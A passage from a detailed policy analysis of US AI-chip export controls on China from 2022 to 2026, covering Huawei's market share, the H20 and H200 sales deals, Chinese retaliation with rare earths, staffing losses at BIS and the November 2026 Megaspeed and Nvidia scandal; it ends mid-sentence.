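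The best version of the Treasury's argument is that the controls alerted China and sped up its own chip industry, and some specialists think this happened. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls' main effect was to speed up the use of Chinese chips and equipment, and cites reports that Beijing told companies to buy domestic products even when foreign ones were more advanced. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* finds that the first controls caused price spikes and job cuts in China's chip industry, but also prompted an all-out national effort. By February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was telling Xi about a network of 2,000 companies working towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency, according to The Cipher Brief.

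The think tank's own papers disagree with one another. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that China made its greatest progress in sectors with no export controls. This is good evidence against the view that the controls are the main cause of Chinese progress. But Washington chose to restrict the technologies that are hardest to copy, so one would expect slower progress there even if the controls made Chinese companies try harder.

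*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which controls can fail in two ways. Very strict controls can accelerate a rival's innovation, and very lenient ones let evasion continue. This seems plausible, but we can't tell from the model whether the actual controls were too strict.

Chinese developers also adjusted to the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes their turn to more efficient models and to software that got more out of the chips they could legally buy. Some of that would have happened anyway, since American companies also want to use compute efficiently.

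China's extra effort has not yet made it self-sufficient in chips. Huawei still manages to sell phones with worse chips. Mallaby reports that its current phones are probably less powerful than those of four years ago, and that they make up for this by sending users' photographs to a data centre for improvement. McGuire thinks the phones are a poor guide to AI, because AI chips are larger and have lower yields, and Huawei's output of computing power is still only a few per cent of Nvidia's. SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

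Whether a faster Chinese effort makes the controls a mistake depends largely on how soon AI transforms economies and armies. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that if the transformation takes a long time, China may become self-sufficient first. The controls would then have sped up its independence and hurt American companies for little benefit. If the transformation comes soon, China's chip industry will still be too small to supply what its developers need. Chhabra, who in September 2025 expected transformative AI within three years, concedes that there is "next to no likelihood" of stopping China's drive for self-sufficiency. He considers the controls worthwhile because they gain time.

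### How much of the Chinese market has Huawei taken?

Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, Arámburo reported for Reuters, citing unnamed sources in the Financial Times. The forecast dates from May and is based on orders Huawei had already received from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Huawei has since raised some prices sharply, so the forecast may prove too low.

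Everyone who measures the market agrees that Huawei's share is rising and Nvidia's is falling, but their figures differ widely. The research firm IDC counts chips shipped. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports IDC's figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports those for the first half of 2026. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) gives estimates from the investment research firm Bernstein. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) reports TrendForce's figures for AI servers, which group all foreign suppliers together.

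| Estimate | Nvidia, 2025 | Nvidia, 2026 | Huawei, 2025 | Huawei, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 55% | 34% (January–June) | 20% | 28% (January–June) |
| Bernstein | about 40% | 8% (forecast) | about 40% | 50% (forecast) |
| TrendForce | 34% (all foreign firms) | 21% (all foreign firms, forecast) | – | – |

Differences in definition probably explain some of this. In a count of units, a cheap card counts the same as an expensive one. Forecasters also disagree about which chips to include in the market. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136 per cent, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards that year.

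Nvidia's account is harder to reconcile with IDC's. Jensen Huang said in 2026 that the company's share in China had fallen to zero, and Nvidia's annual filing describes the company as "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market. Yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped there between January and June. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that IDC did not specify which products these were, or whether they included the banned B200 and B300. IDC may be counting older stock or chips that other companies brought in. Huang has a reason to emphasise the zero figure, because he argues that the controls handed a $50 billion market to Huawei. But companies risk serious penalties for misleading investors in an annual filing, so the filing is fairly good evidence about Nvidia's direct sales.

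A rising market share is also weak evidence of the quality of Huawei's chips when its main competitor is largely shut out. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese chips had taken more than half of the market, while developers still relied on Nvidia to train the most advanced models. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply, so Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes.

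### Beijing turns down permitted chips

Nvidia's Chinese revenue nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to The Wire China, and Bernstein put its share of the Chinese market at 66 per cent in 2024. The National Security Council had argued that the United States had little Chinese dependence left to protect. It may have been right about Xi's government, but two years after the first rules Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia's chips, even versions that Nvidia had weakened to meet American limits.

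The sharp fall came after Washington banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. That July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then pressed companies not to buy the H20. Chinese regulators also summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the H20, citing American legislators' calls for tracking technology in exported chips.

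This is the clearest sign of an attention hazard in the history of the controls. Washington had just relaxed its rule, so a loss of supply can't explain Beijing's reaction, but public remarks by American politicians might. Beijing may have had other motives, such as winning customers for Huawei or bargaining for better chips.

China continued to resist even when offered better chips. The United States agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. By the spring of 2026 Nvidia had licences and orders but had not shipped any, Tom's Hardware reported. American regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. In October Chinese companies still needed Beijing's approval to import Nvidia chips that American rules allowed, according to *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44%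 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026).

Chinese officials were meanwhile creating demand at home. Local governments built AI data centres in 2025, often with an implicit instruction to buy Chinese chips. In October the Communist Party's leadership called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, which was stronger language than in the 2021 plan. The quota for domestic chipmaking equipment followed in December. Chinese companies also acted on the warnings they got, for example by stockpiling foreign memory before the ban of December 2024.

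### Metals, magnets and a borrowed method

China's other response was to restrict materials that it dominates. Its main steps often followed American or allied ones closely:

| Date | American or allied step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Netherlands had just published limits on ASML's machines | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | BIS tightened the chip rules | Limits on graphite |
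| December 2024 | BIS restricted memory and more equipment | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States |
| April 2025 | Trump announced sweeping tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them |
| October 2025 | BIS had just extended the Entity List to companies' subsidiaries | Much wider controls on rare earths |

On a visit to Beijing in July 2023, Janet Yellen criticised China's new rules on gallium and germanium, which are used in chips and solar panels, according to WRAL TechWire. Her department had opposed the strictest version of the American rules. Fortune (2023) reported that she also offered to discuss Chinese concerns and possibly respond to "unintended consequences" of American policy. Her hosts received her warmly but gave no sign of changing their industrial policy.

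Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage, because manufacturers of cars, weapons and electronics need magnets made from them. When China suspended rare earth exports in 2025, Washington retaliated with controls on chip design software. It lifted those controls in July in exchange for Beijing's agreement to resume some sales.

China's October 2025 rules suggest that it had also learned from the American method. Beijing claimed authority over foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the US does for American technology under the foreign direct product rule. It also singled out buyers who wanted the materials to make chips at 14 nanometres or below, close to the limit BIS had set in 2022. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, Beijing suspended the rules for a year.

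Chivvis and Hsia describe China's response to the American restrictions of 2023 and 2024 as "comparatively subdued". China took its harshest measures in 2025, when the controls were part of a public fight. This seems to favour quiet governance, although publicity was not the only difference. The rare-earth limits of April 2025 answered tariffs on almost all Chinese goods, and by then China also had a stronger chip industry and a better idea of its leverage. China's export ban of December 2024 came one day after BIS announced new rules on memory and chipmaking equipment, and few American voters can have noticed those rules.

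## How did the controls become an open political fight?

The open fight began in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, when BIS issued a rule limiting AI chip sales to most of the world and Nvidia attacked it publicly. Under Donald Trump, the argument turned to China. Trump banned one Nvidia chip, allowed it again in return for a share of the revenue, and then allowed a much better one, over objections from members of both parties. By October 2026, the controls regularly caused arguments in Washington, but there is little sign that voters were interested.

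### A rule for most of the world

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. According to The Wire China, officials feared that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and they rushed out a worldwide licensing system in response. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes how it divided countries:

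| Countries | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Effectively no restrictions |
| China and other countries under a US arms embargo | The existing strict controls |
| All others | Licences, with limits on total computing power |

The last group included Israel, India, Switzerland and EU members such as Poland. Each year, a small buyer there could import chips with a combined total processing performance of 26.9 million without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,832 each. A company that met BIS's security standards could have the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips in a country by the end of 2027. BIS considered that amount about one generation behind what the most advanced models would need.

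The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without training it again. For closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, BIS would normally refuse to let the weights leave the first group of countries if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. At full rated speed, 1,700 H100s would need almost two years to do that many operations, so a small buyer could not easily train such a model instead of importing one. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one.

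Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". The charge of secrecy was partly fair, because BIS again issued an interim final rule, which left the public to comment afterwards. But the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) that the rule came from a broad interagency process, so many officials had seen it.

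BIS had made the October 2022 rules in much the same way, but this time many more people had a reason to complain. EU officials feared losing access to chips, AI executives said the rule would hold back the industry, and the trade groups for chip companies and toolmakers wrote to Biden in protest (Virtualization Review, 2025). Biden was probably not the main audience for Nvidia's statement, which also praised the first Trump administration at length a week before Trump returned to office.

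The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule. The delay gave exporters time to prepare, and it also gave the new administration time to drop the rule before its main requirements applied. David Sacks, Trump's "AI czar", said on X in May that the rule had to go. Five days later, and two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

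The administration had not replaced the rule by July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that it was not worth replacing, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The administration made separate deals instead. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* reports that licences for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia required a matching investment in the United States, so officials had to negotiate each case individually.

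### The H20 and the 15 per cent

Trump began by tightening the controls on China. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, and of AMD's similar MI308. It notified the two companies by letter, as the Biden administration had in August 2022. Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion. In July the administration agreed to let sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

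A month later, on 11 August, Trump said that Jensen Huang had asked him for permission to sell the H20, and that he had asked for 20 per cent of the revenue in return. They settled on 15 per cent, and AMD accepted the same terms. Some of BIS's lawyers and career staff learned of the arrangement from the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Thea Kendler, who had overseen licensing at BIS under Biden, said that this kind of quid pro quo "doesn't belong in national security."

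Nvidia had good reason to accept. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it would have sold about $7.1 billion worth of H20s in the quarter ending in late April 2025, but lost $2.4 billion of those sales to the ban. A 15 per cent share of the full amount would have been $1.1 billion, less than half of what the ban cost, even though the ban affected only the last weeks of the quarter.

The payment was probably illegal. The 2018 export control act forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* points out that in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports, even though Congress had approved it and called it a user fee. The government's best defence is that H20s travel to China from Taiwan and so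 may not count as exports from an American state, but that would not exempt the payment from the ban on licence fees.

But a court could rule on the deal only if someone sued, and Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, did not expect Nvidia or AMD to challenge a deal they had agreed to. The act also keeps most BIS decisions out of court, which gave a president selling exemptions from the 2022 rules the same protection as the officials who wrote them.

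The administration was slow to put the arrangement into legal form. Nvidia's finance chief said in late August that BIS had approved some H20 licences and that the company could ship those chips without paying. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying them, so the 15 per cent share may have raised very little money. One Trump official told The Wire China that the episode looked worse than it was, because the H20 had needed no licence under Biden and now did.

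### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. The United States had kept the H100 from China since 2022, and the H200 calculates about as fast and has more memory. A letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee noted that, hours before Trump's announcement, the Justice Department had said it had broken up a network smuggling advanced AI chips to China.

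Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), citing one person familiar with the discussions, reports that Trump had concluded the risk was low because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. The comparison is misleading because, although Huawei can link enough chips to match an Nvidia system, it can't make many of those systems, and the controls were meant to limit the total.

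The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. The H200 still needed a licence, but BIS would now consider applications case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, an exporter had to meet these conditions, among others:

- The chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
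- Shipments of that chip to China and Macau come to no more than half of those to American customers.
- The sales do not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample before export.
- The buyer screens its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The performance limit was more than four times the licensing threshold of 4,800 and almost nine times the H20's score. The conditions were fairly strict, though several protected American customers from shortages and had little to do with how China might use the chips.

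BIS issued the rule without a public comment period, under the same exemption it used in 2022. Officials argued in 2022 that advance notice would let Chinese buyers stockpile, but that reason does not apply to a rule that permits sales. The exemption had helped experts tighten controls quickly, but the law also allowed others to use it, including to loosen controls.

The 25 per cent took the form of an import tariff on certain advanced chips "not intended for use in the United States" (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, 2026). Dong (2026) explains in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that an import tariff can apply to chips bound for China because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they have to enter the United States for the laboratory test. Almost all chips that stay in the country are exempt.

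This makes it easier for the government to deny that it charges for licences. But it also strengthens the argument that the charge is an unconstitutional export tax, because the chips now leave from the United States. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group and was looking for plaintiffs, suggests cloud companies, rival chipmakers and American customers facing higher prices, all of whom could claim that the sales harmed them.

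### Many licences, few deliveries

Chip companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them between December 2025 and May 2026. The figures became public only in November 2026, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers, whose approvals add up to 572,000 chips:

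| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

If each approved chip counts as one H100, the total is about equal to the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. It is also almost a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates was available to Chinese developers at the end of 2025. Sales on that scale would have undone much of what the controls had achieved.

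The committee stressed that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The listings are less damning than they sound because the department added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that "very few" H200s had gone to China. ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August, after Beijing began to grant import licences case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong seems to satisfy both governments, because American export rules treat it as part of China and Beijing doesn't count it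 as the mainland. But Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

Tom's Hardware had earlier blamed the delay on slow processing at BIS. That may explain the first months, but a BIS table from 11 May lists the 879,868 chips as approved but not shipped, so by then Beijing was the more likely obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* also reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Chinese industrial policy did more than American export policy to keep the H200 out of China in 2026.

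### From agency review to a meeting with the president

In 2021 and 2022, cabinet departments argued for months over the chip controls before Biden chose between their positions. According to The Wire China, Nvidia's Jensen Huang later bypassed the bureaucracy and went directly to Trump. Trump afterwards called the H20 chip "obsolete", which two analysts thought sounded very much like Nvidia's private talking points.

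Jeannette Chu, a former senior adviser at BIS, wondered how the usual interagency review of H20 licences could stay objective after the president had made a deal. A former State Department official said that decisions on AI had become concentrated in a few people, particularly Lutnick and Sacks. The December decision on the H200 was perhaps more orderly, since officials reportedly weighed options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything.

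Huang did not get all he wanted. In August 2025 Trump suggested he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, pointed out that even with half its performance, Nvidia's B300 would outperform the H100. Saif Khan, who had helped design the controls, said that unlimited sales of such a chip would effectively cancel the policy. In November Trump ruled out Blackwell sales to China, and the H200 was the compromise.

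In Culpepper's cases, managers won by supplying expertise that officials lacked. Nvidia had done this badly under Biden, and its success in 2025 depended instead on persuading one person, President Trump. This was possible because the designers of the controls had kept the policy within the executive branch, where a president could change it without anyone else's approval.

The government made its decisions in private even though the fight over them was public. Fewer people in government seem to have examined the 15 per cent deal than had examined the October 2022 rules before they were published.

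### The experts leave

The people who designed the 2022 rules held political posts, and most would have left with Biden anyway. But Trump also removed his own appointees, and his administration closed two technology offices. One former official compared the result to "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The White House later closed Feith's whole directorate, where Tarun Chhabra had led work on the controls, and replaced it with a supply chain team. In July the State Department closed its office for emerging technology.

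BIS lost many of its specialists too. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that at least 30 per cent of the staff working on export policy and licences had gone. A later Bloomberg analysis, summarised by Tom's Hardware, found that the bureau as a whole had lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent, since 2024. Kessler insisted on examining nearly every licence himself and told companies to call him if they wanted one approved. But he had limited access to Lutnick, and other officials drafted the May 2025 controls on chip design software without BIS staff.

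The average licence took 76 days in the first half of 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Staff losses may not explain the whole increase, because the bureau was also handling more complicated cases.

It is also unclear how much the departures changed the big decisions, since Trump could have overruled a full staff of experts just as he ignored a small one. The effect is easier to see in the administration's reasoning. In June 2025 Lutnick told legislators that China could make far fewer advanced chips than it needed. In August Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. An expert staff would at least have pointed out the disagreement.

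### Controls as bargaining counters

China said US export controls were economic weapons. American officials had always told other governments that the controls were for national security, and Matt Axelrod, who ran enforcement at BIS under Biden, recalled that the United States had consistently denied China's claim. The denial became hard to sustain after Washington lifted its controls on design software and reopened H20 chip sales as part of an exchange for rare earths.

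Later in 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a firm already on it. Without that rule, a listed firm can buy through a subsidiary until BIS lists the subsidiary too. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, according to *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

Ordinary listings stopped as well. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that Commerce had listed no Chinese company since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported that the department was holding back more than 100 names, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Feith says BIS reportedly used private letters to restrict sales to one Chinese chip plant. If so, officials were still using quiet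 methods, because a public listing might have upset the trade talks.

In fairness to Trump, American manufacturers did need the magnets, and a government that will never trade a control gets less from having it. The Treasury had once hoped to use China's dependence as leverage in talks over AI, whereas Trump used it to get magnets. But Beijing has now seen that threatening retaliation works, so it has good reason to do the same against every new control.

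### Should the United States sell?

Supporters of selling chips to China start from the Treasury's old point about dependence. They argue that as long as Chinese developers write software for Nvidia's chips, the American system remains the standard and the revenue funds American research instead of Huawei's. Nvidia's spokespeople warn against a "repeat" of 5G, the mobile technology in which they say America lost its lead. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler says that controlled sales of the H200 will strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

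Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's 2025 AI plan, adds that China's army will use AI whether or not Washington allows the H20. Ball calls the military rationale "a nice lie" and thinks the controls are about commercial competition. Chhabra's concession about weapons simulation partly supports Ball. If they are right, the sales put less at risk than the official rationale implies.

Feith makes the strongest case against the sales. In his view, computing power is the one input to AI that China badly lacks, and the H200 is far better than anything China can make in quantity. He argues that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong measure of success, because Chinese firms would use the chips to train better models and sell cloud services around the world that compete with American ones. He also doubts that selling China chips would stop it from making its own, since it came to dominate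 solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. Liza Tobin, who worked on China for both Trump and Biden, calls the sales a "bridge" from China's present chip shortage to self-sufficiency.

The case for selling Nvidia chips to China depends largely on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to them. Since Huawei had no trouble selling its chips in 2026, most Nvidia sales would have added to China's computing power, which favours Feith's position for now. If Huawei's output eventually catches up with demand, each Nvidia sale would take a customer from Huawei, and the case for selling would be stronger. A more immediate problem for the dependence argument is that Beijing keeps rejecting the chips.

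### What set off the fight?

Of the explanations for the fight, ChatGPT's fame fits the timing worst. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but the controls remained mostly a matter for specialists for the next two years. ChatGPT's success did make the chips much more valuable, which raised the stakes for everyone else.

Nvidia was worth about $300 billion when the October 2022 rules came out and $4 trillion by the summer of 2025. The chief executive of a company that size can get a meeting with any president. But Nvidia was already enormous in 2024, and its lobbying still failed to stop BIS from adding new restrictions. China was also less important to Nvidia by then, since its share of the company's revenue had fallen from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024.

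The expansion of the rules more likely started the public quarrel, since Nvidia and the trade groups attacked the Diffusion Rule while Biden was still president. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, acknowledges that selling more chips abroad makes diversion to China more likely, while selling fewer leaves a gap that Chinese companies might fill. Once officials tried to settle that tradeoff for the whole world, they could no longer do it quietly. However, the later disputes over the H20 and H200 concerned only China and did not depend on the Diffusion Rule.

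The change of president mattered most, but not because of party. Trump's first administration had begun the campaign against Huawei, and in 2023 the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee criticised BIS for being too kind to business. But in 2025 Trump treated the controls as something to trade. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, had said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", so a Democratic successor to Biden might also have relaxed the controls somewhat, though it is hard to imagine one asking Nvidia for a percentage of its sales.

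### Loud in Washington

Republicans and Democrats attacked the sales in similar terms. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, both objected to the 15 per cent deal. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter of protest to Lutnick five days before Trump announced the H200 decision. Moolenaar later demanded an explanation of that decision (Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*). In July 2026 the Republican Bill Huizenga lost his temper with Kessler over whether Chinese companies could keep Blackwell chips they should not have had, and called his answers "a frickin' circle".

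Legislators, former officials, lawyers, think-tank researchers and executives carried on this fight. As of October 2026, there had been no public campaign like the Swiss one over executive pay. Members of Congress introduced bills to limit the sales, but the administration could keep allowing them without much fear of voters.

This helps to reconcile events with Culpepper's theory. He expects business to lose power as the public pays more attention, yet Nvidia gained most after the controls had become a public controversy. The controversy involved presidents, committees and the press but not many voters, so the kind of public attention that matters in his theory probably remained low. The fight gave Nvidia a new way to win, and it gave Nvidia's opponents a public platform but little power to punish anyone.

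Kessler gave Congress the list of H200 applications in confidence, so for most of 2026 legislators who had read it could not tell the public how many chips the government had agreed to let China buy.

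## What did the Nvidia scandal of November 2026 change?

The scandal probably hastened a rule against renting large numbers of AI chips to Chinese companies. Officials had been drafting the rule since at least August 2026. The scandal also made chip controls front-page news and led to Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive. By the start of December, prosecutors had announced no charges against Huang, Nvidia or Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of the scandal.

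### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed rents out time on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to customers that include Chinese companies. It became an official Nvidia partner in 2023 and bought more than $4.8 billion of chips over about two years, according to *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's assets grew roughly 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion.

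Growth that fast was a good reason to look into the company, but it could have come from legal business. Chinese developers were short of chips, and US rules generally let them rent chips abroad. American officials suspected that Megaspeed had also sent chips on to China, which would have been illegal.

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) says investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its sales records, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, identified in the statement as its chief executive. (She is not related to Jensen Huang.) The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

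How the case moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting based on unnamed officials. By that account, Nvidia's general counsel told BIS officials in an August 2025 email that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed Nvidia to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce paused its own work at the Justice Department's request.

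Commerce says it followed the rules throughout. Prosecutors can have good reasons to ask an agency to stand back from a criminal case, so the transfer alone isn't evidence of interference.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026. This omission is harder to explain. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, but its private list did not legally bind the other companies that sell servers with Nvidia chips. An Entity List entry would have required all of them to get a licence to sell to Megaspeed.

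Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for acting late. Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If Trump is right, the delay had much the same cause as the long pause in listing Chinese companies. Singapore says it asked Washington for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance".

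### Three weeks in the news

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October | The New York Times reports that US intelligence agencies believe Alice Huang was close to Jensen Huang and was passing information to Beijing |
| 4 November | The chairs of three House committees ask Jensen Huang to attend a closed briefing |
| 8 November | The Times reports that a classified memo had warned senior officials about the relationship in May |
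| 9 November | Trump says the FBI is "looking into" the matter |
| 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 13 November | Bessent says of the delay over Megaspeed that "Commerce has the pen" |
| 16 November | BIS files its rule on remote access |
| 17 November | Commerce and Justice publish their joint statement, and news breaks of Nvidia's new export control committee |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect |

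The allegations about Alice Huang come largely from unnamed officials. The Associated Press could not confirm the reports about the relationship, and NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) had not confirmed them either. China denies trying to ensnare Jensen Huang. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets were compromised. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal exports. It later promised to cooperate and hired an American law firm to count its chips.

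Jensen Huang's resignation is weak evidence that anyone held him responsible for where the chips went. Bragg writes that Trump and Nvidia's board stood by him after the first reports, and that his position collapsed only after reports of a relationship with an executive who worked directly under him. The claims that Megaspeed was smuggling chips had been public since 2025 and had caused far less outcry. This fits the finding of Culpepper and colleagues that scandals move opinion by turning a complicated policy into a simple moral story, though the moral story here had little to do with export policy.

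Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. Its existing trade compliance team will report to the new export control committee, according to *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026). That could give compliance staff more influence inside the company, but a new reporting line does not by itself make Nvidia better at finding out who ends up with its chips.

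In Congress, the two parties questioned different people. The Republican House chairs wrote to Nvidia's chief executive about possible national security risks and set the briefing for 18 November. The Senate Banking Committee also asked to hear from him. Senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees wrote to Lutnick instead. They asked whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry, and requested documents by 1 December (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, separately challenged Commerce's handling of Megaspeed (EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026)).

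The Department of Justice said it was commenting on an open investigation, which it doesn't usually do, because of the public interest in this one. It also defended its record, saying that 17 people had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. The statement doesn't accuse Nvidia or any Commerce official of wrongdoing, but the two departments were describing their own conduct.

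### What the new rule requires

BIS could not simply treat renting as an export, because it had advised companies that it wasn't one. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS took this position on cloud computing in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. The new rule leaves much of that position in place and controls the chips instead. Anyone sending AI chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

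Computing power counts as significant when the chips serving these customers have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is:

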